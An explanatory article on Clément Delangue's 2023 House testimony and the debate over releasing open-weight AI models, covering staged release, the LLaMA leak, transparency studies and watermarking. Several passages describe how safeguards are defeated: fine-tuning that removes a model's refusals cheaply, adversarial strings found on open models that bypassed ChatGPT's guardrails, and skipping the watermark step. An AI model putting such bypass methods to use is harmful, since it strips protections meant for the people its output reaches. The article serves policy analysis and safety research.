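# Clément Delangue's June 2023 testimony to Congress on open AI

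## The hearing and the dispute over releasing AI models in June 2023

On 22 June 2023, Clément Delangue told the US House Science Committee that the country should encourage open-source artificial intelligence and open science, which means publishing research, methods and data so that others can check them and build on them. Delangue is a co-founder and the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share and download AI models. He argued that openness makes AI safer and spreads its economic gains beyond a few large firms. Jason Matheny, who sat on the same panel, wanted developers to test the largest models before publishing them, because nobody can undo a release. They disagreed about how developers should choose between giving a model away and keeping it while letting others use it remotely.

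### What a developer gives away

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic on them. The weights start out random. During training, the program predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents, compares its prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. After training, almost everything the model can do is stored in the weights. Training is expensive, but copying the finished file costs next to nothing. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology put the cost for OpenAI's GPT-4 at over $100 million in its *Hearing Charter* (2023), a briefing paper for the session.

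A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private. Customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and the model runs on the developer's machines. The developer can log the requests, suspend an abusive customer, fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. It can also add guardrails, which are measures meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests.

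Publishing the weights ends that arrangement. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model in private, study its inner workings, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning can turn a general model into a good legal assistant, but it can also remove the guardrails. The developer sees none of this and cannot recall the model, because deleting the original does not delete the copies.

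An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. Strictly speaking, an open-source model also comes with its code and enough information about its data for others to study and rebuild it. Few people distinguish between the two. Delangue often calls any open-weight model "open source". VentureBeat, reporting on his testimony, called Meta's LLaMA a "popular open-source LLM" (large language model), although Meta had licensed it for non-commercial research only and chosen who could have it.

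### The range of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts a developer's options for releasing a model into six levels, ranging from releasing nothing to releasing everything. Irene Solaiman wrote the paper at Hugging Face after working on how to release models at OpenAI.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | DeepMind's Gopher |
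| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or chat window on the developer's servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | Access for other programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

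Downloadable release corresponds to open-weight release, and fully open release corresponds to open source in the strict sense. Staged release does not quite fit the scheme because it describes a timetable more than a degree of access.

A developer can also gate access by requiring people to identify themselves or accept terms first. This works fairly well for a hosted model, because the developer can revoke access at any time. Solaiman judged gating technically unreliable for downloads, because researchers share files with one another, but she thought it was still a useful obstacle. Leaks can also disrupt a planned delay. In 2022 Stability AI meant to let people try its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before it published the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

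According to Solaiman, making a model more open makes it easier for outsiders to audit it and use it in research, but harder for anyone to control what people do with it. Closing a model leaves decisions and power with the few organisations rich enough to train one. It also doesn't stop every attacker, since some attacks need only the ability to send queries. Among prominent systems from 2018 to 2022, she found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights) tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed.

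### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI had tried a middle course four years before the hearing, releasing a model in stages. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones to fabricate news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. The 355-million-parameter version followed in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

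*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did in those nine months. The company signed agreements with four research institutions. Cornell University, for instance, studied how readily people fall for machine-written disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists might use the model. OpenAI's staff also watched online forums for signs of abuse. They saw people discussing misuse, but few explicit plans and no large-scale misuse, and most of those people lacked the skill to carry it out. The team admitted that it could not observe what governments or capable criminal groups were doing.

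The delay could also work only until others reproduced GPT-2. Students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish his version after talking to researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy could no longer work for GPT-2 because a motivated group could reproduce it from what OpenAI had already described.

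Both camps can cite this episode in their favor. The harm OpenAI feared did not visibly occur, which supports those who thought the caution excessive. But GPT-2 was a weak model that still needed close human supervision to produce convincing messages in bulk, so the lack of visible harm is poor evidence about stronger models. The camps were also not yet divided as they would be in 2023. Hugging Face itself held back some of its language models in 2019.

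### The quarrel by the spring of 2023

By 2023 OpenAI had stopped taking a middle course between open and closed release. It withheld the weights of GPT-3 and then of GPT-4, and with GPT-4 it also stopped disclosing key details of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) omits the model's size, the hardware, the make-up of the training data and the training method. The company cited competition and safety as its reasons for the omissions.

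OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong", and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*). But he told Kahn (2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe ...'*) that the secrecy around GPT-4 was primarily competitive, because OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its work quickly. He said safety would become a reason for withholding information as models grew more capable. Three months later, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology told its members in the hearing charter that companies were closing their models chiefly for fear of large-scale misuse, whereas Sutskever had given competition as the main reason for GPT-4.

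Google was publishing less too. Fox Business's *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* relayed a Washington Post report that Google would let its researchers publish AI papers only after the company had had a chance to use the findings in products. This mattered to the rest of the field because Google researchers had published the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind GPT-4 and most of its rivals. Google later tightened the rule into a six-month embargo on papers it considers strategic, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in early 2025 that he thought his company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, though Fortune (2025) reported his caveat that not all his colleagues agreed.

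Meta tried to limit access to its LLaMA models but lost control of them. It announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. CyberScoop noted in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that the models matched or beat much larger ones, such as GPT-3, in benchmark tests. Meta gave the weights to researchers whom it approved case by case. About a week after it began taking requests, someone posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the post to 3 March. Meta tried to have copies taken down. Vice reported in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that Delangue posted one of the takedown notices and cautioned users against uploading the weights. His idea of openness evidently did not include publishing a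 model against its owner's terms.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up with the worst of both worlds, a model still fairly closed to the general public but within reach of every malicious actor who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, worried that nobody knew the full capabilities of such systems and that each one in circulation raised the chance of somebody finding a dangerous one.

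On 6 June, sixteen days before the hearing, two senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak of LLaMA. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), accused the company of releasing the model without any meaningful assessment of the risk. They argued that a company can update a centralised model when people abuse it, whereas an open one remains available to criminals for good. ChatGPT refused to write a note from a supposed son begging for money, they said, but LLaMA wrote one. They asked, among other things, whether Meta had considered offering the model through an API instead, and whether it had any rule for when a model becomes too capable to publish.

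The senators accepted much of the case that Delangue was about to make. Open models, they wrote, let more people find and fix vulnerabilities, allow research that closed systems do not, and help keep a few corporations from dominating the field. They offered little evidence of harm from LLaMA itself. They cited automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot built on the model, which gave wrong and troubling answers until Stanford took it down. Their serious examples involved other models. People had used Stable Diffusion to make pornographic fakes of real people, and had used ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware, phishing and fraud. LLaMA's weights had circulated for only three months, so the lack of worse cases proved little. But the senators did not ask how much LLaMA added to what a fraudster could already do with other tools, which researchers call marginal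 risk.

### The hearing

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology opened its hearing, "Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest", shortly after ten in the morning. According to the committee's official transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the chairman, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, said the purpose was to explore how Congress could support the development of AI "so that it advances our national interest". He cited a Stanford ranking in which nine of the ten universities publishing the most AI papers were Chinese, and he wanted the leading research to stay in America and rest on democratic values. The hearing's charter listed the opportunities and risks of open-source AI among six overarching questions, and Lucas named the open-source community among the groups whose help Congress needed.

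Five witnesses testified:

- Jason Matheny, president and chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. He had led White House policy on technology and national security.
- Shahin Farshchi, general partner at Lux Capital, a venture capital firm with $5 billion under management.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.
- Rumman Chowdhury, Responsible AI Fellow at Harvard University, who had run Twitter's work on machine-learning accountability.
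- Dewey Murdick, executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

None of the witnesses came from OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic, so the companies whose release decisions were in dispute did not have to defend those decisions that morning. They could still reach members of Congress outside the hearing. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, recalled that Altman had met members at a breakfast about a month earlier and had doubted whether anyone could still match the largest firms' computing power.

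### Hugging Face and its investors

Hugging Face runs a public platform for sharing machine learning models, datasets and applications. Delangue told the committee that 15,000 organisations used it, most of them small, and that they had shared over 200,000 open models, 5,000 of them in the previous week, along with 50,000 datasets and 100,000 applications. These are the company's own figures, and they count a student's experiment as one model, just as they do a major language model. The site also lets developers gate access to what they share. *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (Delangue, 2023) presents such controls as part of the company's approach, so the platform already hosted models at several of Solaiman's levels.

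Sharing a public model on Hugging Face is free. The company makes its money from paid subscriptions, rented computing power for running models, and private hosting and technical support for businesses. The more models developers publish, the more people have reason to visit the site, and the more of them may pay. If the leading developers all kept their weights private, Hugging Face would have much less to host. The company had raised over $100 million by the time of the hearing, and VentureBeat reported its 2022 valuation as $2 billion.

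Lux Capital had led Hugging Face's most recent funding round, so the panel of five included both the platform's founder, Delangue, and a partner at one of its main investors, Farshchi. Lucas mentioned the investment when he introduced Delangue, and Farshchi (2023) listed Hugging Face among Lux's holdings in *Written Testimony Before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology*. He also listed MosaicML, which hosted its open models on Hugging Face and competed with OpenAI. MosaicML's selling point was that customers got the whole model and could keep their data to themselves, whereas OpenAI offered only an API.

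OpenAI had the opposite interest. It sold access to GPT-4 by subscription and through its API, and would have struggled to charge for a model that anyone could download. Farshchi advised Congress to be suspicious when companies cite competition and safety to justify a lack of transparency. The advice was reasonable after what Sutskever had said in March, though Farshchi was an investor who stood to gain if Congress followed it.

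## What Delangue argued and the evidence he gave

In a written statement and five minutes of oral testimony, Delangue argued that outsiders can check open systems, that safety research depends on access to models, that openness limits the power of large companies and spreads the profits, and that open research made the United States the leader in AI. These claims don't depend on one another. He cited a Stanford study of legal compliance and a method for marking machine-written text as examples of openness making AI safer.

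### The benefits he claimed

Delangue argued that researchers with access to a model and its training data can learn how it behaves, audit it and work on its faults, whereas illegal or harmful data can stay hidden from them in a fully closed system. He told Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, that outsiders report biases that a model's builders would miss. He compared Hugging Face to a library in speaking to Darrell Issa, a California Republican worried about copyright. He said society should accept the use of copyrighted work for open science but treat private commercial use differently, and added that nobody could tell which works a closed system had been trained on.

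Rumman Chowdhury gave the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology better evidence for auditing than Delangue did. At Twitter, her team had opened an image-cropping algorithm to public scrutiny. According to the committee's transcript, she said outsiders found that adding a single dot to a photo could change the crop, and that the algorithm tended to cut out people in camouflage. But she wanted independent researchers to have access to closed models as well, through audits and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). Her example shows that outside scrutiny works, but publishing weights is only one way to allow it.

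On economics, Delangue wanted many people finding new uses for AI, not just a few organisations improving the most capable models. His examples were marble cutters who used AI to identify materials and a print shop that used it to generate designs for T-shirts and phone covers. He also expected companies to rely mostly on small, specialised models, which cost less to run and use less energy. He told Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that a bank's customer chatbot, for example, does not need to explain the meaning of life.

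If that forecast is right, a business can do without a training run costing $100 million, and the few firms that can afford one have less power over everyone else. Delangue based it on what he saw companies do on Hugging Face, though companies satisfied with a large hosted model have less reason to use the site. Small models have found uses. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal, but this example doesn't show how much of the market such models will take.

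Delangue attributed American leadership to published work: the transformer paper, Google's BERT language model, the latent diffusion paper behind Stable Diffusion, and free programming tools such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. His list also included two of Hugging Face's own tools, transformers and diffusers. Most of these examples are papers and software, so they are better evidence for open science than for publishing weights. A company can describe a method without releasing the model it trained, as Google did with its PaLM language model. Some of the work was also not American, since the latent diffusion paper came mainly from researchers in Munich and Heidelberg. Lieu asked how America could stay ahead if rivals copied everything, and Delangue replied that its lead had been shrinking as research became less open.

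### The risk he conceded and his remedies

Delangue conceded in writing, though not in his opening statement to the committee, that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors". He added that people can misuse any system, open or closed. As a remedy, he proposed "ethical openness", which combines documentation, technical safeguards and moderation.

The main form of documentation is the model card, a standard document stating what a model is for, how its makers built and tested it, and where it fails. Delangue's colleague Margaret Mitchell had pioneered the format, and he said the platform had more than 250,000 cards. He argued that having to write down serious risks discourages developers from going further in an unsafe direction, and that the record lets others review their decisions. He also recommended gated access, staged release, datasets that people can opt out of, and Responsible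 AI Licences, which forbid certain uses of a model.

Most of these measures weaken once someone has the weights. A model card helps honest users but does not prevent misuse. Gating had already failed to contain LLaMA. A developer can enforce a licence only after finding out who broke it. Delangue also cited the safety filter that accompanied Stable Diffusion, but it was separate software that anyone running the model at home could switch off.

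Moderation should be the strongest part of the scheme, at least for "Spaces", the applications people use on Hugging Face's own website. In July 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan (2026), the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Delangue about sexual deepfakes made there. She cited tests by the watchdog group AI Forensics, reported by WIRED, in which seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily undressed a photographed woman when given a six-word prompt. In a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, the researchers saw signs that 3% moderated their output, and none checked prompts or uploaded images.

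Hugging Face's rules already banned sexual content made without consent. The company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. But it hosted these tools on its own site and could take them down, so the usual excuse for open models, that nobody can recall a downloaded copy, does not apply.

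### What he asked Congress to do

Delangue wanted detailed documentation for every AI system, however open, covering both the model and its datasets, but he did not ask Congress to make anyone publish weights. He also wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST had written a general framework for managing AI risks, and he thought it should add guidance for particular kinds of system, such as language models. He said researchers still had poor ways of measuring biases and environmental impacts.

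He backed the National AI Research Resource, a proposed pool of computing power and data for researchers who lack a large company's budget. He told Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, that researchers need good data, skilled people and access to AI systems as well as computing power. The National Science Foundation began a pilot of the resource in January 2024.

When Chairman Lucas asked how to avoid stifling innovation, Delangue recommended regulating uses of AI in particular fields rather than the technology as a whole. He said governments should treat software the same way. The same language model can write T-shirt slogans or advise patients, and only the second use calls for medical rules. Jason Matheny had just answered that nobody may know the dangerous uses of the largest models in advance. Delangue's approach also suited Hugging Face, because it would put most of the duties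 on companies that apply a model and few on platforms, like Hugging Face, that distribute it.

### The Stanford study of the draft EU AI Act

A week before the hearing, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, scored ten developers on how well their main models met requirements in the draft law, which the European Parliament had just adopted. The draft had 22 requirements for developers of foundation models, which are models that others can adapt to many tasks. The researchers used the 12 they could assess from public information. Three of these covered training data, two covered computing, four covered the model itself and three covered its deployment.

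Developers could earn 0 to 4 points on each requirement, for a maximum of 48. Under the team's *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance*, for example, a developer earned one point each for disclosing its energy use, emissions, how it measured them and what it did to reduce them. Two authors scored every developer independently and agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The whole team then settled the differences.

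Tech Brew's *Stanford* (2023), Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) and The Decoder reported these totals, among others:

| Model | Developer | Release in June 2023 | Points out of 48 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience, with Hugging Face | Open | 36 | 75% |
| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | Open | 29 | 60% |
| PaLM 2 | Google | Closed | 27 | 56% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Closed | 25 | 52% |
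| LLaMA | Meta | Weights for approved researchers | 21 | 44% |
| Claude | Anthropic | Closed | 7 | 15% |
| Luminous | Aleph Alpha | Closed | 5 | 10% |

BLOOM, a language model that hundreds of researchers built together, did come first in the Stanford assessment, as Delangue said. He wrote that it scored "above 75%", but it scored exactly 75%, and Bommasani and colleagues had written "at least". He also wrote that "many" developers scored below 25%, but only the three he named did. These errors are minor, but he also left out more important results. He didn't mention that PaLM 2 and GPT-4 both beat LLaMA, which the Stanford team counted among the open releases, or that open developers generally did worse on deployment.

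The deployment requirements covered labelling machine-made content, stating where in the EU a model was available, and giving documentation to the companies that build on it. PaLM 2 earned 11 of the 12 points. A developer that runs its own service can label the output and knows where it offers the service, but it can do neither for copies on other people's computers. Developers that released their models did better on data and computing, where EleutherAI earned 19 of 20 points. Taking the higher of OpenAI's and BigScience's scores on each requirement gives 42 points, so each did well on some requirements that the other neglected.

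The study shows that a fully open project can document itself unusually well, but it is much weaker evidence that openness makes AI safer. Many of the 12 requirements reward disclosure, which favours a project that publishes nearly everything, and the team could not assess a few of the most substantive requirements. No developer explained why it could not reduce its remaining risks. Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote the study, told Axios that developers often did not disclose how well their safeguards worked, so "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are."

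### What open weights leave hidden

BLOOM's makers published much more than its weights, but most developers of open-weight models do not. Someone who has only the weights can repeatedly test a copy of the model that never changes. The model may repeat passages it has memorised, but they cannot recover a full list of the training documents from it. To answer Issa's question about copyright, an auditor needs the data or a good description of it.

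*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as the sources of training data and the number of users. Publishing a model's weights satisfies only one indicator. The companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 a year earlier, though several indicators were also harder to satisfy.

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five developers of open-weight models outscored the eight others in every broad area. The two groups average about 50 and 35. Much of that gap comes from IBM, which scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. The other four open-weight developers average about 39. AI21 Labs scored 66, but DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, and Meta lost 29 points in a year. Among the six companies scored every year since 2023, Meta (open-weight) and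 OpenAI (closed) fell from the top two places to the bottom two.

Training data remained one of the subjects companies disclosed least about. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the training data information requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. A public consortium in Switzerland showed that fuller release is possible by training a national model on public supercomputers and publishing the weights, the data and the training code. Delangue's argument about auditing applies well to that model, but only partly to models from DeepSeek or Meta, which don't come with everything an auditor would want.

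### The watermarking research on Meta's OPT

Delangue's other example was a watermark for machine-written text, which researchers at the University of Maryland developed using Meta's downloadable OPT models. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described the method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a program converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token. The watermark changes this procedure slightly:

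1. The program takes the previous token and computes a number from it with a fixed formula.
2. That number starts a pseudorandom generator, which produces numbers that look random but come out the same whenever it starts from the same place. The generator puts a share γ of the vocabulary on a "green" list and the rest on a "red" list.
3. The program adds a small bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
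4. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token as usual. Then it repeats the process with a new green list.

If γ is 0.5, green and red tokens start out equally likely, and δ is 2, the bonus raises the chance of drawing a green token from 50% to about 88%. Where only one word fits, as in the middle of a famous name, the bonus changes almost nothing. The text therefore still reads normally, but it contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

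To check a text, an investigator recreates the green lists and counts. This requires the formula and the generator but not the model. Someone writing without the watermark should hit green tokens about a share γ of the time. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the test is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over the expected number, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. If T = 200, γ = 0.5 and G = 140, chance would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. The surplus is 40, so z ≈ 5.7. An unmarked text would score that high roughly once in a hundred million times. A shorter text with the same proportion of green tokens gives weaker evidence. With 35 green tokens out of 50, z is only 2.8, below the threshold of 4 that the Maryland team used.

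Paraphrasing a watermarked text makes the watermark harder to detect. In a follow-up paper of June 2023, which Delangue also cited, the Maryland researchers found that after people had thoroughly paraphrased a text, detecting the watermark at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 took about 800 tokens on average.

This work supports Delangue's claim about research access. The Maryland team had to change the scores at every step, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. But they worked mainly with a small, 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, and private access for researchers would also have been enough for the experiment. Because the weights were public, neither the team nor anyone repeating the work needed permission.

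It supports his claim about safety much less. Researchers used an open model to develop the watermark, but it works best on closed models because it is in the program that draws the tokens, not in the weights. A company that hosts a closed model can apply the watermark to every answer, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip step 3 and produce unmarked text.

Researchers have since tried to build the watermark into the weights. In GaussMark (2025), by Block, Sekhari and Rakhlin, the developer adds a little secret random noise to some of the weights before release. The model's text then carries a faint statistical trace, whichever program is used to sample the tokens, and the developer can use the secret noise to test for it. The trace also has to survive changes to the model. Gloaguen and colleagues tested existing methods in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025)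 and found that none held up reliably when users fine-tuned a model, merged it with another or compressed it.

MarkTune, a method published in December 2025, trains the model itself to strengthen GaussMark's signal while preserving the quality of the model's writing. In reported tests, the watermark withstood paraphrasing and fine-tuning. But a person with the weights can train the model for longer than the testers did, or switch to an older open model that never had a watermark.

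## The case for restricting release, from the hearing to the 2026 debate over bans

Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, asked the panel how the country could keep basic AI research open without endangering national security. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's transcript, Jason Matheny answered that people were only starting to learn how the largest models might help someone develop cyber weapons, biological weapons or mass disinformation. He wanted the government to require red teaming and evaluation before anyone published or open-sourced such a model, because afterwards "we're unable to take it back."

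Delangue added that secrecy slows the United States more than China and had done so for a few years. He gave no evidence for the comparison and did not respond to Matheny's proposal, which did not call for secrecy. It would have let a developer publish a model after testing it and finding nothing alarming. Delangue's own "ethical openness" included staged releases, so the two men were closer than the exchange suggests. Their main difference was that Matheny wanted the law to require testing of the model itself, while Delangue wanted it to address particular uses.

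Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, asked for much the same tests on closed models. He proposed risk assessments before training and red teaming before deployment. Companies would report any cluster of more than 1,000 AI chips, any training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and any model with more than 100 billion parameters. They would also have to protect large models from theft. To enforce some of this without a new agency, he suggested using federal contracts to require cloud providers to impose safety testing on every customer training a large model.

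Those thresholds would have exempted almost everything on Hugging Face. By outside estimates, even GPT-4 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same figure four months later to decide which developers had to report to the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. But such a threshold catches dangerous models only as long as they need that much computing to train, and developers keep finding ways to make models more capable with less.

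### Papers, weights and audits

When Ted Lieu asked how America could lead if its competitors copied everything, Delangue pointed out that the T in ChatGPT stands for "transformer", the design Google published in a 2017 paper. Lieu did not object to open research but worried about products being copied. He described an immigrant in his district who was building a much faster chip and had come to America partly because its laws would stop others from copying it. Lieu also wondered how a company makes money from a model it gives away, but said he would like to hear more about that later.

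Releasing a model's weights differs from publishing a paper because it gives rivals the result of the developer's spending for free. A rival who has only read the transformer paper still has to hire engineers, collect data, buy chips and pay for the training run.

Keeping the weights private does not stop all copying. A developer can still use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and this requires only the ability to send the stronger model questions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that industrial-scale distillation could bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, though not level with them. Anthropic has a commercial reason to complain about distillation, but if Amodei is right, closing a model protects a fairly short lead.

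Rumman Chowdhury wanted outsiders to examine models without necessarily receiving copies. Chowdhury (2023) called it irresponsible to release purely closed systems, because nobody independent can check their effects. She argued that privacy-enhancing technologies, which let someone analyze sensitive material without seeing or keeping it, had largely answered companies' usual objection that outside access would expose trade secrets and private data. She pointed to Europe's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers access to large platforms' data. She also wanted legal protection for people who look for flaws uninvited, since companies can sue them under anti-hacking laws.

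Chowdhury's proposal would give auditors most of what Delangue wanted for them, without waiting for a company to publish its weights. It would not help his print shop or marble cutters, who need a model they can use cheaply and adapt. Chowdhury also admitted that few people have the skills for such audits and that technology companies hire many of those who do.

### The fuller case for holding models back

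Two papers later in 2023 expanded Matheny's short answer into a full argument. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues wrote about models capable enough to threaten public safety. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release, when users find new ways to prompt a model or connect it to other tools. By then, a developer that has published the weights can no longer respond, and regulators cannot identify everyone who has a copy.

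"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report the most capable models, and some way of enforcing the standards, possibly by licensing. The standards would include risk assessment before deployment, outside scrutiny, and monitoring after deployment. Several of the paper's authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which could easily afford to comply, so licensing could protect these companies from smaller competitors as well as protect the public from dangerous models. At the hearing, Zoe Lofgren had preferred registration to licensing because she doubted that Congress knew enough to decide who should get permission. Chowdhury told her that an onerous licence would stop students from experimenting, and suggested that any such duty should depend on how many people a product reaches.

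In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, published in September 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues accepted that open-source software is often more secure because many people look for its bugs, but they doubted that the same would hold for AI. A programmer can usually fix a bug in ordinary software with a few lines of code and send everyone the update. Nobody knows how to remove a dangerous ability from a model so cleanly, and a criminal with the old weights has no reason to install the new ones. An attacker can also study an open model to find tricks that work on closed ones. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University showed this in July 2023 by using open models to find strings of text that also got past ChatGPT's guardrails.

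Seger and colleagues thought that most models should stay open, but that some future models would be too risky to publish, at least at first. They also thought that developers could get many of the benefits of open release in other ways. Developers could give auditors privileged access, offer researchers a special API that shows more of the model's workings, and pay rewards for reported flaws. They could also share profits or give the public a say in decisions, to spread money and power more widely.

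These substitutes preserve the research benefits of open release better than the economic ones. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers keeps its patients' records in the building, and no supplier can raise the price or withdraw the model. Auditor access to a closed model gives the hospital neither advantage. Most of the substitutes also depend on the developer's consent unless a law requires them.

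### How much harm an open model adds

Defenders of open release replied that the critics had counted the harm people could do with a model without subtracting the harm they could do anyway. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, in February 2024. Chowdhury was a co-author, as was Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face. They set out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of an open model:

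1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Work out how much of that harm people can already do without open models, for instance with a search engine or a closed model.
3. Identify the existing defences, such as spam filters against phishing.
4. Look for evidence that open models add harm on top of this, in spite of those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the added harm.
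6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Most earlier research on misuse had skipped some of these steps. Researchers might show that a model can write a persuasive phishing email without checking whether writing the email was ever the hard part. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk of automated hacking to be low at the time, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They judged the marginal risk of sexual images of real people made without their consent to be considerable, because open image generators had made such images much easier to produce and good defences were lacking. The applications that Senator Hassan complained about in 2026 fit the second case.

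The framework is right about what to measure, but it has two weaknesses as a rule for deciding on releases. First, its baseline shifts because every published model becomes part of what people can already do, so a series of releases can each add a little risk and together add a lot. Second, the best evidence of harm comes from actual misuse, which for an open model happens after the release has become irreversible. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who has to prove their case. Someone who fears a rare catastrophe will want evidence of safety before release, while someone who expects modest harms and large benefits will want evidence of danger before a ban.

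The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, studied the question under Biden's executive order and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. It compared open models with closed models and other existing technology, much as Kapoor and colleagues had recommended. The agency saw benefits for research, competition and small businesses, and found too little evidence of added danger to justify restrictions. Delangue could claim that finding as a win, but the NTIA did not rule out future restrictions, so Matheny could still argue for them. It advised the government to collect evidence on risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if models crossed them.

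### Whether guardrails survive release

The NTIA's advice to keep watching matters most if developers cannot build lasting protection into the weights, and so far they mostly can't. Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a little more training can undo this. In late 2023 researchers removed most refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

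The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into few refusals when it tested leading open-weight models in 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published that July, reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a hacking task. When it did, the testers only had to ask again and didn't need to alter the model.

Protection may last longer if a model is never trained on the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The protection lasted through a good deal of later training on such documents, but the model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A model can be useful to most people without much knowledge of virology, but it is hard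 to imagine one that writes and repairs software well without any knowledge that would help a hacker.

OpenAI tried a different precaution that same month, before it published its gpt-oss models. Assuming that somebody would strip out the guardrails, its staff trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and in biology only slightly better than open models already available, so the company went ahead with the release. This test was close to what Matheny had asked for, and it also followed the logic of marginal risk.

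### The four-to-seven-month gap

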